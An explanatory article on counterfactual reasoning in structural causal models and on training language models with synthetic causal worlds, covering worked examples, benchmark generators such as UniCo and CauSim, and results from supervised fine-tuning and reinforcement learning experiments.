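# Training AI on synthetic causal worlds to answer real counterfactual questions

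## What a counterfactual question asks, and why the true answer is never observed

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different. For example, when a patient with pneumonia does not recover on one antibiotic, the family may ask whether the patient would have recovered on another. Courts ask such questions when they assign blame, and economists ask them about policies that no government enacted. Nobody ever sees what the other drug would have done for that patient, so there are no observed correct answers on which to train an AI system. Some researchers therefore train on synthetic causal worlds, which are simulated systems whose builders know every mechanism, so a program can compute the answer to any counterfactual question about them.

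The doctor cannot settle the family's question by giving the second drug a week later, because by then the infection has run for another week and the first drug has already affected the patient. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, spelled out the two assumptions such a test requires. Temporal stability means that the response to a treatment does not depend on when it is given. Causal transience means that neither the earlier treatment nor the measurement of its result affects the later response. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, Holland's own example, but hardly ever for a sick person. Trying the second drug on a similar patient does not settle the question either, because it assumes that the two patients would respond identically. Careful matching can make that assumption plausible but cannot prove it.

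Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference is that we can never observe both how a unit (a patient, a school pupil, a plot of land) responds to a treatment and how the same unit would have responded to the alternative. Further tests on the patient do not remove the problem. A blood culture might show which bacterium caused the infection, but concluding that the other drug would have worked still requires an assumption about how that drug acts.

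### Structural causal models and interventions

The usual way to write such assumptions down is a structural causal model (SCM): a set of equations, one per variable, each computing the variable from its direct causes and a hidden noise term. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it formally as four things:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
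- a set V of variables that the model explains;
- a set F of functions, one for each variable in V, of the form v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and u for its share of the background;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

The arrow in the third item means that changing a cause changes its effect, but changing the effect does not change the cause. In a medical SCM, one setting of U represents one patient, including everything about that patient that the equations do not track. Once U is set, the equations determine all the other variables.

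An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to x from outside. In the SCM, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone, which cuts X off from its usual causes. A counterfactual makes the same replacement for one particular case, keeping that case's hidden circumstances unchanged. In *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the framework, writes it as Y<sub>x</sub>(u), the value Y takes in situation u after this replacement.

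This is the standard reading of "what would have happened", but not the only one. It keeps the background conditions fixed and breaks one law. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explores the opposite choice, which keeps the laws intact and changes the background conditions to account for the different event.

### A worked example

Let X be the dose of a drug and Y a recovery score, and suppose Y = 2X + U, where U averages 0 across the population. A patient took a dose of 1 and scored 5. What would the patient have scored at a dose of 3? Pearl computes the answer in three steps.

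1. **Abduction** infers the hidden circumstances from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, this patient has U = 3.
2. **Action** replaces whatever determined the dose with X = 3.
3. **Prediction** runs the altered equations with the inferred U: Y = 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

A similar question is what the average score would be if everyone took a dose of 3. This question is about the whole population, so U keeps its average of 0 and the answer is 6. The answer to the first question is 9 because it uses the observation that this patient scored 3 points above what the dose alone would predict. Whatever caused that difference would still have been there at the higher dose. A system that answers 6 to the first question has skipped abduction and answered the second question instead.

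*A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) states a shortcut for linear equations as a theorem. The counterfactual estimate of Y is the best estimate of Y given the evidence, plus the slope of the total effect times the change in X. Here that gives 5 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 9, as before.

Outside such simple cases, the result is quite sensitive to how the noise enters the model. Suppose the true equation were Y = (2 + U)X. The same observation again gives U = 3, and the average under do(X = 3) is again 6, but the counterfactual score is now 15. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactuals depend on the details of the SCM, including its noise terms. Often the evidence narrows down U without determining it. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over U, and the counterfactual is also a distribution.

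### The causal ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, called the causal ladder. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted. Counterfactuals, at the top, concern what would have happened had something been different, in a case whose actual outcome we already know. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that the three-step procedure covers all three levels, since it answers intervention questions when abduction is left out and questions of association when the action is left out.

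Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented medical example in which the answers at each level differ greatly. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Hypertension occurs only among resistant patients, and doctors prescribe a drug mostly to people with hypertension. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

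| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of those who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone had to take it? | 25% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went untreated and died, what share would have survived with it? | 2% |

Giving the drug to everyone would greatly reduce survival, which would be 40% if nobody took it, even though the drug looks excellent by association alone because only 32% of untreated patients survived. The doctors in the example chose well, because treatment would have saved hardly any of the untreated patients who died and would have killed about 90% of the untreated patients who lived.

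A randomized trial could measure the middle row of the table, but no experiment could measure the bottom row, because it concerns people who died untreated and whose outcomes under treatment can't be observed. All three figures were easy to compute only because the example's inventors wrote the equations. The short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* states the general rule that trials can answer questions at the second level, while questions at the third require structural equations or at least some knowledge of their properties.

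### Treatment effects, and what a trial can measure

Medicine and economics usually put these questions in terms of treatment effects. The individual treatment effect is one unit's outcome with the treatment minus its outcome without it. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives another four years on standard treatment but would have lived only one more year with a new surgery. The surgery's effect on Joyce is minus three years. In a real hospital, the records would show only the four years she lived on standard treatment.

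*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines two averages of this quantity. The conditional average treatment effect is its mean among units that share the same recorded characteristics, such as age and stage of disease. The average treatment effect is its mean over the whole population.

Researchers can estimate average effects because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, a fact Holland relies on heavily. This lets the two means come from different people. If a coin flip decides who gets which drug, the two groups are alike on average, and subtracting one group's mean outcome from the other's estimates the average effect. Repeating the subtraction within subgroups estimates conditional average effects.

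Nothing similar works for the pair of outcomes belonging to one patient. Even an enormous trial yields two separate distributions, one per drug, with no record of how the outcomes in one match up with those in the other. Danisman and colleagues express what is missing as a correlation ρ between a unit's two outcomes, which remains unknown even under randomization. It governs how much the effect varies from person to person:

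variance of the individual effect = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome with and without treatment. Suppose a trial finds both to be 10. Its outcome data would look the same whether ρ is 1 or 0. If ρ is 1, the variance is 0 and the drug has the same effect on everybody. If ρ is 0, the variance is 200, and a drug with no average effect could be helping many patients while harming as many others.

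The equation Y = 2X + U is the easy case because raising the dose from 1 to 3 adds 4 points for every patient. The individual and average effects are therefore equal, even though the predicted scores, 9 and 6, differ. Holland calls this the assumption of constant effect. Researchers can test it in part by comparing subgroups, but they cannot confirm it for individuals. When the assumption fails badly, Holland says, the average effect may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, "no matter how carefully we estimate it."

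### Three kinds of counterfactual question

Two questions on the same rung of the ladder can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what information the person answering them has.

A *fully specified question* gives the whole causal model, so answering it takes only computation. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds such questions from short computer programs with a hidden input. One program draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8 and takes a visible input x. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r times x otherwise. If the program returned −4 for x = 10, what would it have returned for x = 20? Since r − 10 = −4, r was 6, and the answer is 6 × 20 = 120. Anyone who already knows r can skip the abduction, which leaves only a question about intervention. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that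 many earlier tests of "counterfactual" reasoning in large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) allowed abduction to be skipped in this way.

A question phrased in medical terms can still be fully specified. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) asks how big a tumor would have been had the patient received a certain drug, and supplies the rules for how the drug affects a blocker and how the blocker affects the tumor. Answering requires no medical knowledge, only working through those rules carefully, which can still be hard when there are many variables.

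A *data-only question* supplies observations without the causal model that produced them. A typical one provides a table of several thousand patients, with their characteristics, the drug each received and the outcome, and asks how a given patient would have fared on the other drug. Danisman and colleagues work on such questions. The answer may not be identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions may not determine it uniquely. Bareinboim (2025) points out that identifiability depends on the query, the assumptions and the data together, so a table that is sufficient to answer one question can be insufficient for another, no matter how many rows are added.

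An *open question*, such as the family's question about the other antibiotic, comes without a causal model or a complete dataset. Before abduction can start, somebody has to decide which variables matter, how they influence each other and which evidence bears on them, and competent people may well decide differently.

Most training of language models on counterfactuals uses fully specified questions, although most questions people ask are open. Astorga and colleagues, for example, assume an explicit SCM as input and leave it to future work to have language models fill in missing causal specifications. High scores on fully specified questions are therefore evidence that a model can compute counterfactual answers, but only indirect evidence about the rest of counterfactual reasoning.

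### Training on known answers

Most research in this area uses two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on worked answers, which it learns to imitate. Vashishtha and colleagues, for instance, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reproduce step-by-step solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

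Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. The language model writes its own attempts at each problem (24 in the same experiments), a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Astorga and colleagues use a method in between. Their language model writes solutions, a program runs the SCM to check them, and they fine-tune only on the correct ones.

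RLVR requires a known answer, because the reward depends on whether the model's answer is correct. SFT can use unchecked solutions, but the model then learns their mistakes too, and for the pneumonia patient nobody could find out which solutions were wrong. In a synthetic world, a program computes the answer, even when the answer is a set of possible outcomes. In some of the programs that Vashishtha and colleagues wrote, several hidden values fit the same observation, and the model must list every possible outcome to get the reward. Astorga and colleagues accept any one outcome that fits, so a model can get the full reward without identifying that the facts allow more than one.

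The proposal is to train AI systems on synthetic worlds, where a program can compute the answers, and then use them on real questions, whose answers nobody can compute. There are roughly four views of this proposal. The most hopeful is that abduction, action and prediction make up a general procedure, which a system can learn in synthetic worlds and apply anywhere. Others expect a training set with enough random worlds to include one close to the real world. Sceptics expect trained systems to learn the patterns of their training worlds and do badly when those patterns change. The fourth view is that skill matters little, because real questions lack the causal assumptions needed to determine an answer, and practice on worlds that come with those assumptions cannot supply them.

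## How a causal world with computable counterfactuals is built

Researchers call a program that samples synthetic causal worlds a generator, and its distribution over worlds the prior. Most generators first sample a graph, then give each variable a mechanism and some noise, choose a question, compute the answer, write the question out, and throw away trivial or faulty questions. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes one complete world from its generator, UniCo, with questions but no answers. The world has only four variables, so the answers take a few lines of arithmetic.

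### From a graph to a question

UniCo begins with a random set of variables that have no causes. It adds the others one at a time, each with one or two causes picked at random from the variables already there. Every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one, so no loops can form. The generator then shuffles the labels, because otherwise a model could infer the causal order from the numbering. It also rejects any graph with the same shape as an earlier one, leaving 4,238 graphs of 3 to 10 variables for training and 372 for testing.

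In the printed example world, a language model has turned the four variables into questions about a dispute between church and government in Argentina over a bishop's remarks. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Variable | Causes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| E: the dispute escalates | none | 0.9 |
| B: the bishop repeats the remarks | E | 0.3 if E = 0; 0.6 if E = 1 |
| G: the government removes the bishop from a post | B, E | 0.4 if B = 0, whatever E is; 0.8 if B = 1 and E = 0; 0.3 if B = 1 and E = 1 |
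| T: the public sees a threat to religious freedom | G, E | 0.7 if G = 0 and E = 0; 0.1 if G = 0 and E = 1; 0.1 if G = 1 and E = 0; 0.9 if G = 1 and E = 1 |

The numbers are random and have nothing to do with Argentine politics.

In an SCM, all the randomness comes from the noise, so a table of probabilities has to be converted into one. UniCo does this by giving every entry in the table its own hidden coin. When the dispute has escalated and the bishop has repeated the remarks, the government does what the coin for that situation shows, and that coin comes up "remove" 30% of the time. There are eleven coins: one for E, two for B, and four each for G and T. The results of all eleven together specify one complete case, the u of the previous section. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction for a dataset called RLCausal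 and draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1.

The generator makes a question by assigning roles to some of the variables. If T is the outcome and B is observed, the question is about association: how much more often does the public see a threat when the bishop repeats the remarks? Forcing B instead of observing it makes this a question about intervention. To make a counterfactual question, UniCo also adds G as evidence: among cases in which the government left the bishop in the post, how likely would the public have been to see a threat if someone had forced the bishop to repeat the remarks?

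### Computing the answer

The intervention question needs only a method called variable elimination, which removes variables one at a time by summing over their values. Suppose somebody forces B = 1. To eliminate G, work out the chance of T for each value of E:

- if the dispute escalates, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34;
- if it does not, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22.

Eliminating E then gives 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.328. This saves little work with four variables, but ten binary variables have 1,024 joint settings, and elimination avoids listing them all. Exact calculation still becomes much slower as graphs grow and variables take more values, so Lu and colleagues use only binary variables.

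The counterfactual takes more work, because the observation G = 0 is evidence about the coins. Four situations are compatible with it.

| What happened | Probability, together with G = 0 | Chance of T had B been 1 |
|---|---|---|
| E = 1, B = 1 | 0.378 | 0.10 |
| E = 1, B = 0 | 0.216 | 0.34 |
| E = 0, B = 1 | 0.006 | 0.70 |
| E = 0, B = 0 | 0.042 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the bishop repeated the remarks, so forcing the bishop to repeat them changes nothing and the bishop keeps the post. In the second row, the bishop stayed quiet, so the government's decision came from a different coin. The outcome of the coin for "escalated, remarks repeated" is still unknown, which gives 0.34 as before. Weighting the last column by the middle column and dividing by the middle column's total, 0.642, gives 0.194. A solver that skipped abduction would have answered 0.328.

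The general tool for such questions is the twin network. It holds two copies of every variable, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, and each noise term points into both copies. Here that makes eight variables and eleven coins. The solver enters G = 0 in the factual copy. In the other copy it cuts the arrow into B, sets B to 1 and computes the probability of T. Because both copies depend on the same coins, evidence in one changes the probabilities in the other. The counterfactual is now an ordinary conditional probability in a bigger graph, which variable elimination can compute. The bigger graph needs more computation, though. In the ten-variable worlds of Lu and colleagues, an association or intervention question involves at most 10 relevant nodes, while a counterfactual can involve 30.

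If the world is a program, the builder can also find the answer by running it. UniCo's code version of this question draws the eleven coins, runs the story once as it happened and once with B forced to 1, and drops every run in which the government removed the bishop. Many random runs would give roughly 0.194, and running all 2,048 settings of the coins, weighted by their probabilities, would give the exact answer.

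Like the drug patient's score in the earlier example, the figure of 0.194 depends on how the noise enters the model. The government's decision could come from a single random number between 0 and 1 instead of four coins, with removal whenever the number falls below the probability in the table. Every probability in the table would stay the same, and so would the answer to every association and intervention question. But if the dispute escalated, the bishop stayed quiet and the government did not act, the number must have been at least 0.4. It was therefore also above 0.3, so repeating the remarks could not have led to the bishop's removal. Working through the four rows again gives 0.119 instead of 0.194. Other ways of linking the government's coins give anything from about 0.11 to 0.25.

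Both conventions are in use. Astorga and colleagues instruct their language model to use the single-number convention when it converts probability tables into code. The builder of a world may choose its noise freely, so neither convention is wrong. But a model trained on one generator learns that generator's convention along with the three-step procedure, and real data on these four variables would not reveal which convention holds.

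### When several hidden states fit the observation

A program may draw a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8 and return the remainder when r × x is divided by 4. If it returned 2 for x = 2, then r must be 3, 5 or 7. For x = 3, it would have returned 1 if r is 3 or 7, and 3 if r is 5. Vashishtha and colleagues add a remainder step like this to their training programs because in real situations several hidden states often fit the same facts.

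Their rule requires every possible outcome, so the correct answer here is {1, 3}, although a second score, F1, gives partial credit for 1 alone. Astorga and colleagues would accept either 1 or 3. Their program finds the valid outcomes by trying candidate hidden states, up to a fixed limit, and keeping those that reproduce the observation. Accepting any valid outcome matters mostly for questions about the hidden state itself, because their main experiments use questions with one valid answer. They also require the model to predict every variable in the altered world, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

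Neither rule reflects that 1 is twice as probable as 3 if all values of r are equally likely. RLCausal's scoring does, because its answers are probability distributions, and a response counts as correct if it lies within 0.01 of the true distribution after rounding. For someone deciding between two treatments, a distribution is clearly more useful, but it also takes more arithmetic to compute, so a low score may reflect arithmetic errors rather than bad causal reasoning.

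Ambiguity is harder to remove when the question hides the causal model too. In *ReplaySCM*, Batzoglou (2026) gives language models tables of results from small Boolean worlds under various interventions and asks them to write the mechanisms as formulas. A program then runs the formulas under interventions not in the tables. Several sets of formulas can fit the same results, so the generator keeps a pool of alternatives that still fit and adds experiments to eliminate as many as it can. In the strictest version, no alternative found by the language models or two search programs still fits the results. Batzoglou does not claim that only the true model remains, because the searches were finite.

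### Four generators, and the benchmark before them

Many recent designs respond to CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023. Its 10,112 questions are of ten types, cover all three levels of the causal ladder, and are set in short stories built on hand-picked causal graphs. According to Lu and colleagues, a model has to understand the story, recognize the type of question, and write it as a formula before it can derive and calculate the answer. This breadth is a strength, but as Vashishtha and colleagues point out, it also makes failures hard to diagnose, because a wrong answer could come from any of these stages.

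Dai and colleagues checked 50 random CLadder questions by hand and found problems in 8. Two lacked necessary information, five were ambiguous and one had an incorrect answer. In that last question, the probability of "zuph" is 52%, the probability of "uvzi" is 58% with zuph and 23% without, and the task is to say whether uvzi is more likely than not. The official answer is yes, but the probability of uvzi is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.41, so the correct answer is no. With a sample of 50, the true share of faulty questions could plausibly be between about 8% and 29%, and even 8% would be a problem in a benchmark and a bigger one in training data.

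The same check found no faults in 50 questions from UniCo, which seems slightly too lenient. In the printed prose version of the bishop's world, the government acts 40% of the time in a contained dispute "regardless" of what the bishop does, but the next sentence raises this to 80% if the bishop repeats the remarks. The symbolic and prose versions of the counterfactual also list only the probabilities and omit how the noise works, which only the code version specifies. A careful reader of either could therefore defend 0.119 as well as 0.194.

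| | Where worlds come from | Size | Form of the question | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishtha and colleagues | Code templates | One to three hidden variables | Code, math word problems | The full set of possible outcomes |
| Lu and colleagues | Random graphs | 10 binary variables | Formal description | A distribution within 0.01 |
| Dai and colleagues | Random graphs | 3 to 10 binary variables | Symbols, code, prose | The computed value, or yes or no |
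| Astorga and colleagues | A language model | Up to 10 variables, plus their noise | Code, prose | Any outcome that fits |

Vashishtha and colleagues start from a small number of templates, eight of them for training. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the templates, and people checked them. Each template has slots for whole blocks of code as well as for operators and thresholds, so two programs from one template can branch quite differently. A filter removes near-duplicates. Training programs contain only simple if-else branches. The researchers reserve while-loops, deeper nesting and programs with three hidden variables for testing, so that they can measure transfer to structures absent from training.

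RLCausal uses no stories. Each question states a random ten-variable graph with all its probabilities, so the solver only has to derive and calculate. For a counterfactual, the generator picks the intervention first and then an observation from among its effects, so the solver must trace the observation back to the noise. Lu and colleagues point out that when the full model is given, part of the ladder's usual order of difficulty reverses, and questions of association become harder than questions of intervention. This is because reasoning backward from an observation usually takes more summing than fixing a variable does.

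UniCo has the widest range of questions, with 18 types, six on each level. One type is about the effect of a treatment on the people who actually received it, and another is about the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its cause. Thirteen types come in symbols, prose and code, while the five about the graph alone come only in symbols. For the prose versions, one language model chooses real-world counterparts for the variables to fit a passage from the BBC, Wikipedia or a collection of story summaries, and a second writes the story. Before training on these questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 35.4% of the symbolic ones correctly, but only 19.8% of those in prose and 16.1% of those in code.

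Astorga and colleagues have a language model write the world. When they requested a connected world of 20 variables all at once, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 5. GPT-5's failures mostly had the wrong number of variables, and Qwen's mostly had graphs that fell into separate pieces. Their system, CauSim, therefore adds one variable at a time. The language model receives a summary of the existing world and names a new variable, its causes and its effects. It then writes the code for that variable and revises the code for the variables it affects. An ordinary program checks that the graph is connected and free of loops, that each variable has its own independent noise, and that the code runs. If any check fails, the language model tries again. The program doesn't check whether the mechanisms are plausible, but this hardly matters for the training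 worlds, since their variables have nonsense names such as "mevu".

It matters more when the aim is to turn existing knowledge into a world. One of Astorga and colleagues' three tests uses the NIH Stroke Scale, a points system doctors use to rate how severe a stroke is. The other two use ASIA and CANCER, small standard networks of medical variables. Qwen2.5-7B converted this knowledge into worlds, and its output had to match a GPT-5 version that the researchers had checked by hand.

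| Source | Correct in 100 attempts, one variable at a time | Correct in 100 attempts, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Stroke Scale | 52 | 20 |
| ASIA | 84 | 69 |
| CANCER | 74 | 51 |

These are easy cases. The two networks come with complete probability tables, and the stroke scale is a scoring rule with its dependencies written down. For instance, a patient at the lowest level of consciousness automatically scores 2 for sensory loss. The model is also told to make every score equally likely. The result is at best a faithful model of the form that doctors fill in. It doesn't model what causes strokes or what a treatment would do. A success rate of about half on this is not very encouraging for open questions, where nobody has written down the dependencies. However, Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of 2026.

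### Questions that test less than they claim

A question can have a correct, computable answer and still fail to test counterfactual reasoning. The simplest case is a question that states the hidden variable's value, which makes abduction unnecessary. In a word problem from Vashishtha and colleagues, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food and an unstated service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. The task is to work out what 11 trays would have cost. The discounted food comes to $350.88, so the fee must be 50 cents a tray, and 11 trays would have cost $648.78. If the problem states the fee, the solver no longer needs the first total, even though the question about 11 trays is worded the same way.

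Vashishtha and colleagues use such pairs to measure how much harder abduction makes a problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 93.1% of the word problems when the hidden quantity was stated and 68.6% when it wasn't. The researchers also criticize earlier tests, including well-known ones that change a premise, such as doing addition in base 9 instead of base 10. These test flexibility well, but they contain no hidden state to infer.

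The other failure is harder to notice because the question is about an intervention or a counterfactual, but an easier calculation happens to give the same answer. In the bishop's world, nothing causes E, so the probability of T is the same whether we force the dispute to escalate or observe that it did. For B, the two probabilities can differ because E influences both B and T. Seeing the bishop repeat the remarks is evidence that the dispute has escalated, but forcing the bishop to repeat them is not.

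Dai and colleagues call questions of the first sort causally naive and detect them from the graph alone. For an intervention, their program deletes all arrows leaving the treatment and checks whether any open path still connects it to the outcome, given the evidence. If none does, observing the treatment and forcing it give the same answer. A counterfactual is naive if none of the evidence lies downstream of the treatment, for example when the question supplies E and asks about a change to B. For mediation questions, which ask how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, the program checks whether anything confounds that variable and the outcome.

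Without filtering, 57.9% of UniCo's intervention and counterfactual questions were naive. Rejecting some of them during sampling lowered this to 37.9%. The target was under 30% for every type, but the two mediation types fell only from 95.5% to about 90%, because small random graphs rarely contain the confounding that a hard mediation question needs. The true share of easy questions may well be higher than 37.9%, since for some types the test detects only certain shortcuts.

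Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 29.3% of the naive questions correctly and 17.1% of the rest. On questions about the effect of a treatment on those who received it, the figures were 46.5% and 6.0%. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question can therefore make a model seem capable of counterfactual reasoning that it mostly cannot do. The filter seems to matter less for training, where leaving it out lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

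A graph-based filter also doesn't measure how far the shortcut's answer is from the correct one. The effect of B on T correctly passes the test, but the public sees a threat in 33.4% of cases where the bishop happens to repeat the remarks and in 32.8% where somebody forces him to repeat them. Lu and colleagues' scoring would accept either figure, because both round to 0.33. Their main analysis leaves out questions in which the intervention or observation makes no measurable difference to the outcome, but this question would remain because the public sees a threat in 37% of cases overall. A stricter filter would also compute the shortcut's answer and keep a question only if the two answers differ by more than the tolerance.

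### Simulated physical worlds

A physics simulator can also serve as a causal world. Its mechanisms are the laws of motion, and its hidden circumstances are whatever the observer cannot see, such as an object's mass. The builder gets a counterfactual by changing one thing and rerunning the simulation from the same start.

Three benchmarks from around 2020 established the approach. CLEVRER consists of short videos of simple objects colliding, and some of its questions are about what would have happened without one of the objects. In CoPhy, a system sees how a scene unfolds, such as a tower of blocks falling, and must predict the result of a different starting arrangement. This requires abduction, because the result depends on masses and friction that the system has to infer from the first run. In CausalWorld, a simulated three-fingered robot is given tasks such as pushing and stacking blocks.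 Researchers can intervene on the size, mass or color of the blocks, and so train under some conditions and test under others.

CausalVerse, from 2025, renders much more realistic scenes, including robot manipulation and traffic, and records the true causal variables behind every image. It mainly tests whether a system can recover those variables from what it sees. Text-based worlds skip this step by naming the variables in the question. Astorga and colleagues suggest combining the two lines of work, so that a robot that let an object slip could learn from a computed answer to whether a tighter grip would have held it. So far, they have trained models only on code and text.

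## The view that constructed worlds teach a general procedure

The most hopeful of the four views starts from the fact that counterfactual reasoning takes the same three steps in every domain: abduction, action and prediction. Only the causal model differs between a question about a patient's drug and one about a program's input. Pupils learn algebra on invented problems about trains and water tanks, with answers at the back of the book, and later use it on household budgets, which have no answer key. If counterfactual reasoning transfers in the same way, an AI system could learn it where a program can check the result and then apply it anywhere.

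One objection is that the family asking about the other antibiotic has no causal model to give the AI. Supporters can reply that language models have read a great deal of medicine, law and economics, so they may lack the procedure rather than the knowledge. There is some evidence of such a gap. When Vashishtha and colleagues withheld the hidden value in their programs, the accuracy of strong 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, fell by 25–40%. The reasoning models could run the code forward almost without error, but they often failed to work back from an output to the hidden value behind it.

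If this view is right, gains from training should persist when the structure, wording or subject changes, at least when the question still supplies a causal model. Most of the remaining mistakes should be calculation errors, because the AI will already have learned which steps to follow. Training experiments can test both predictions.

### Early experiments with small networks

The idea predates its use with chatbots. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta and colleagues rewarded a small neural network for solving many small causal problems, each with its own structure. They programmed no causal rules into the network, but after training it chose informative interventions, drew causal conclusions from observations and made counterfactual predictions in structures that were not in its training. However, all of these structures came from the same family of small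 simulated worlds.

In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to experiment just by imitating an expert's recorded experiments. It could if it was allowed to intervene at test time, and it then found and used causal links that were absent from its training data. A system can therefore learn a strategy by imitation, as well as a set of answers, which matters for the dispute over SFT below.

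Vashishtha also led an earlier project, *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, which trained a small transformer on many demonstrations of a single rule: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The demonstrations used short chains, but the model also applied the rule to longer chains and to graphs with branches. The procedure clearly generalized beyond its training examples, although applying one rule is far simpler than computing a counterfactual.

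### From branching code to loops and word problems

The main experiment by Vashishtha and colleagues is the most direct test of this view. They trained models only on their simple if-else programs, then tested them on the code structures reserved for testing and on word problems like Ravi's catering order. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match scores, which allow no partial credit.

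| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Simple if-else, as in training | Nested if-else | Several hidden variables | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| After SFT | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| After RLVR | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

RLVR improved the score in every column and roughly doubled it on questions with several hidden variables, where the 7B model matched an untrained model ten times its size. The score on while-loops more than doubled, but the trained model still gets 92% of those questions wrong. They are solvable, since the 32B model that wrote the SFT solutions answers 63.1% of them correctly.

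SFT did better than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract reports a decrease on unfamiliar tasks, but SFT raised the score at all three model sizes on tasks with several hidden variables, and the score on loops was already so low that its fall from 3.3% to 2.1% means little. The word problems are better evidence against SFT, which failed on them at every model size, whereas RLVR trained on code alone helped at every size and helped larger models more.

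The strongest evidence for this view comes from the smallest model, which has 1.5B parameters. It learned the training task far better from SFT than from RLVR, scoring 44.4% against 20.2%. Yet the RLVR version did better on all three unfamiliar kinds of code, including nested branches (39.6% against 32.0%) and code with several hidden variables (25.2% against 20.7%). RLVR's advantage on new structures therefore cannot come simply from learning the training task better.

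To see how the models went wrong, Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini rate each solution from 1 to 5 on planning and on execution. Planning means using the observed output to work out the hidden value, then carrying that value into the changed case. Execution means doing the arithmetic and tracing the code correctly. As the view predicts, RLVR models had the best planning scores on every test set, while their execution scores fell sharply on programs with loops and on those with several hidden variables. SFT models planned well on familiar programs, but on harder ones they tended to assume an arbitrary hidden value, split the problem into needless cases or try every value in turn. Among untrained models, larger ones were better at execution but not at planning.

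The planning score is flawed, though, because it partly measures whether a solution follows a preferred style. One of the printed test programs shows the problem. The program keeps two running totals. On each pass, it adds the hidden number and a counter (starting at 0) to the first total and twice the counter to the second, then subtracts 5 from the first total if that is the larger. At the end it returns a fifth of the combined total, rounded down. It returned 36 after 10 passes, and the question is what it would have returned after 8. The hidden number is 9 and the answer is 23, but the subtraction depends on the totals at each pass, so the natural way to find the 9 is to trace the loop for several candidates. Under the rating instructions, solutions that start this way get the lowest planning score. Yet trying candidates and keeping those that reproduce the observation is valid abduction,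 and it is how the program of Astorga and colleagues finds its official answers. The untrained 72B model also had lower planning scores than the untrained 7B model on nested branches and on loops, but it got more of both right.

### Practice on meaningless worlds

Astorga and colleagues removed all subject knowledge from training by using worlds written in code with nonsense variable names. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on these worlds, then tested it on new worlds of the same kind and on worlds about topics such as infections and vaccination. The scores below are averages over intervention and counterfactual questions, and count only the model's first attempt.

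| Model | Nonsense-word worlds | Medical worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.73% | 18.26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on nonsense worlds | 39.18% | 31.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.48% | 28.90% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.83% | 39.59% |
| GPT-5.5, untrained on these worlds | 44.73% | 60.88% |

The model never saw a medical world in training, so its rise from 18.26% to 31.07% on those worlds is real transfer to a new subject. Training closed about four fifths of the gap to GPT-5.5 on nonsense worlds but less than a third of it on medical ones, though this comparison is only a rough guide because the researchers did not match the models' settings. All four untrained models scored higher on medical worlds than on nonsense worlds, by 3.5 to 16 points, while the trained model scored 8 points lower. Some of what it learned must therefore be specific to the nonsense worlds.

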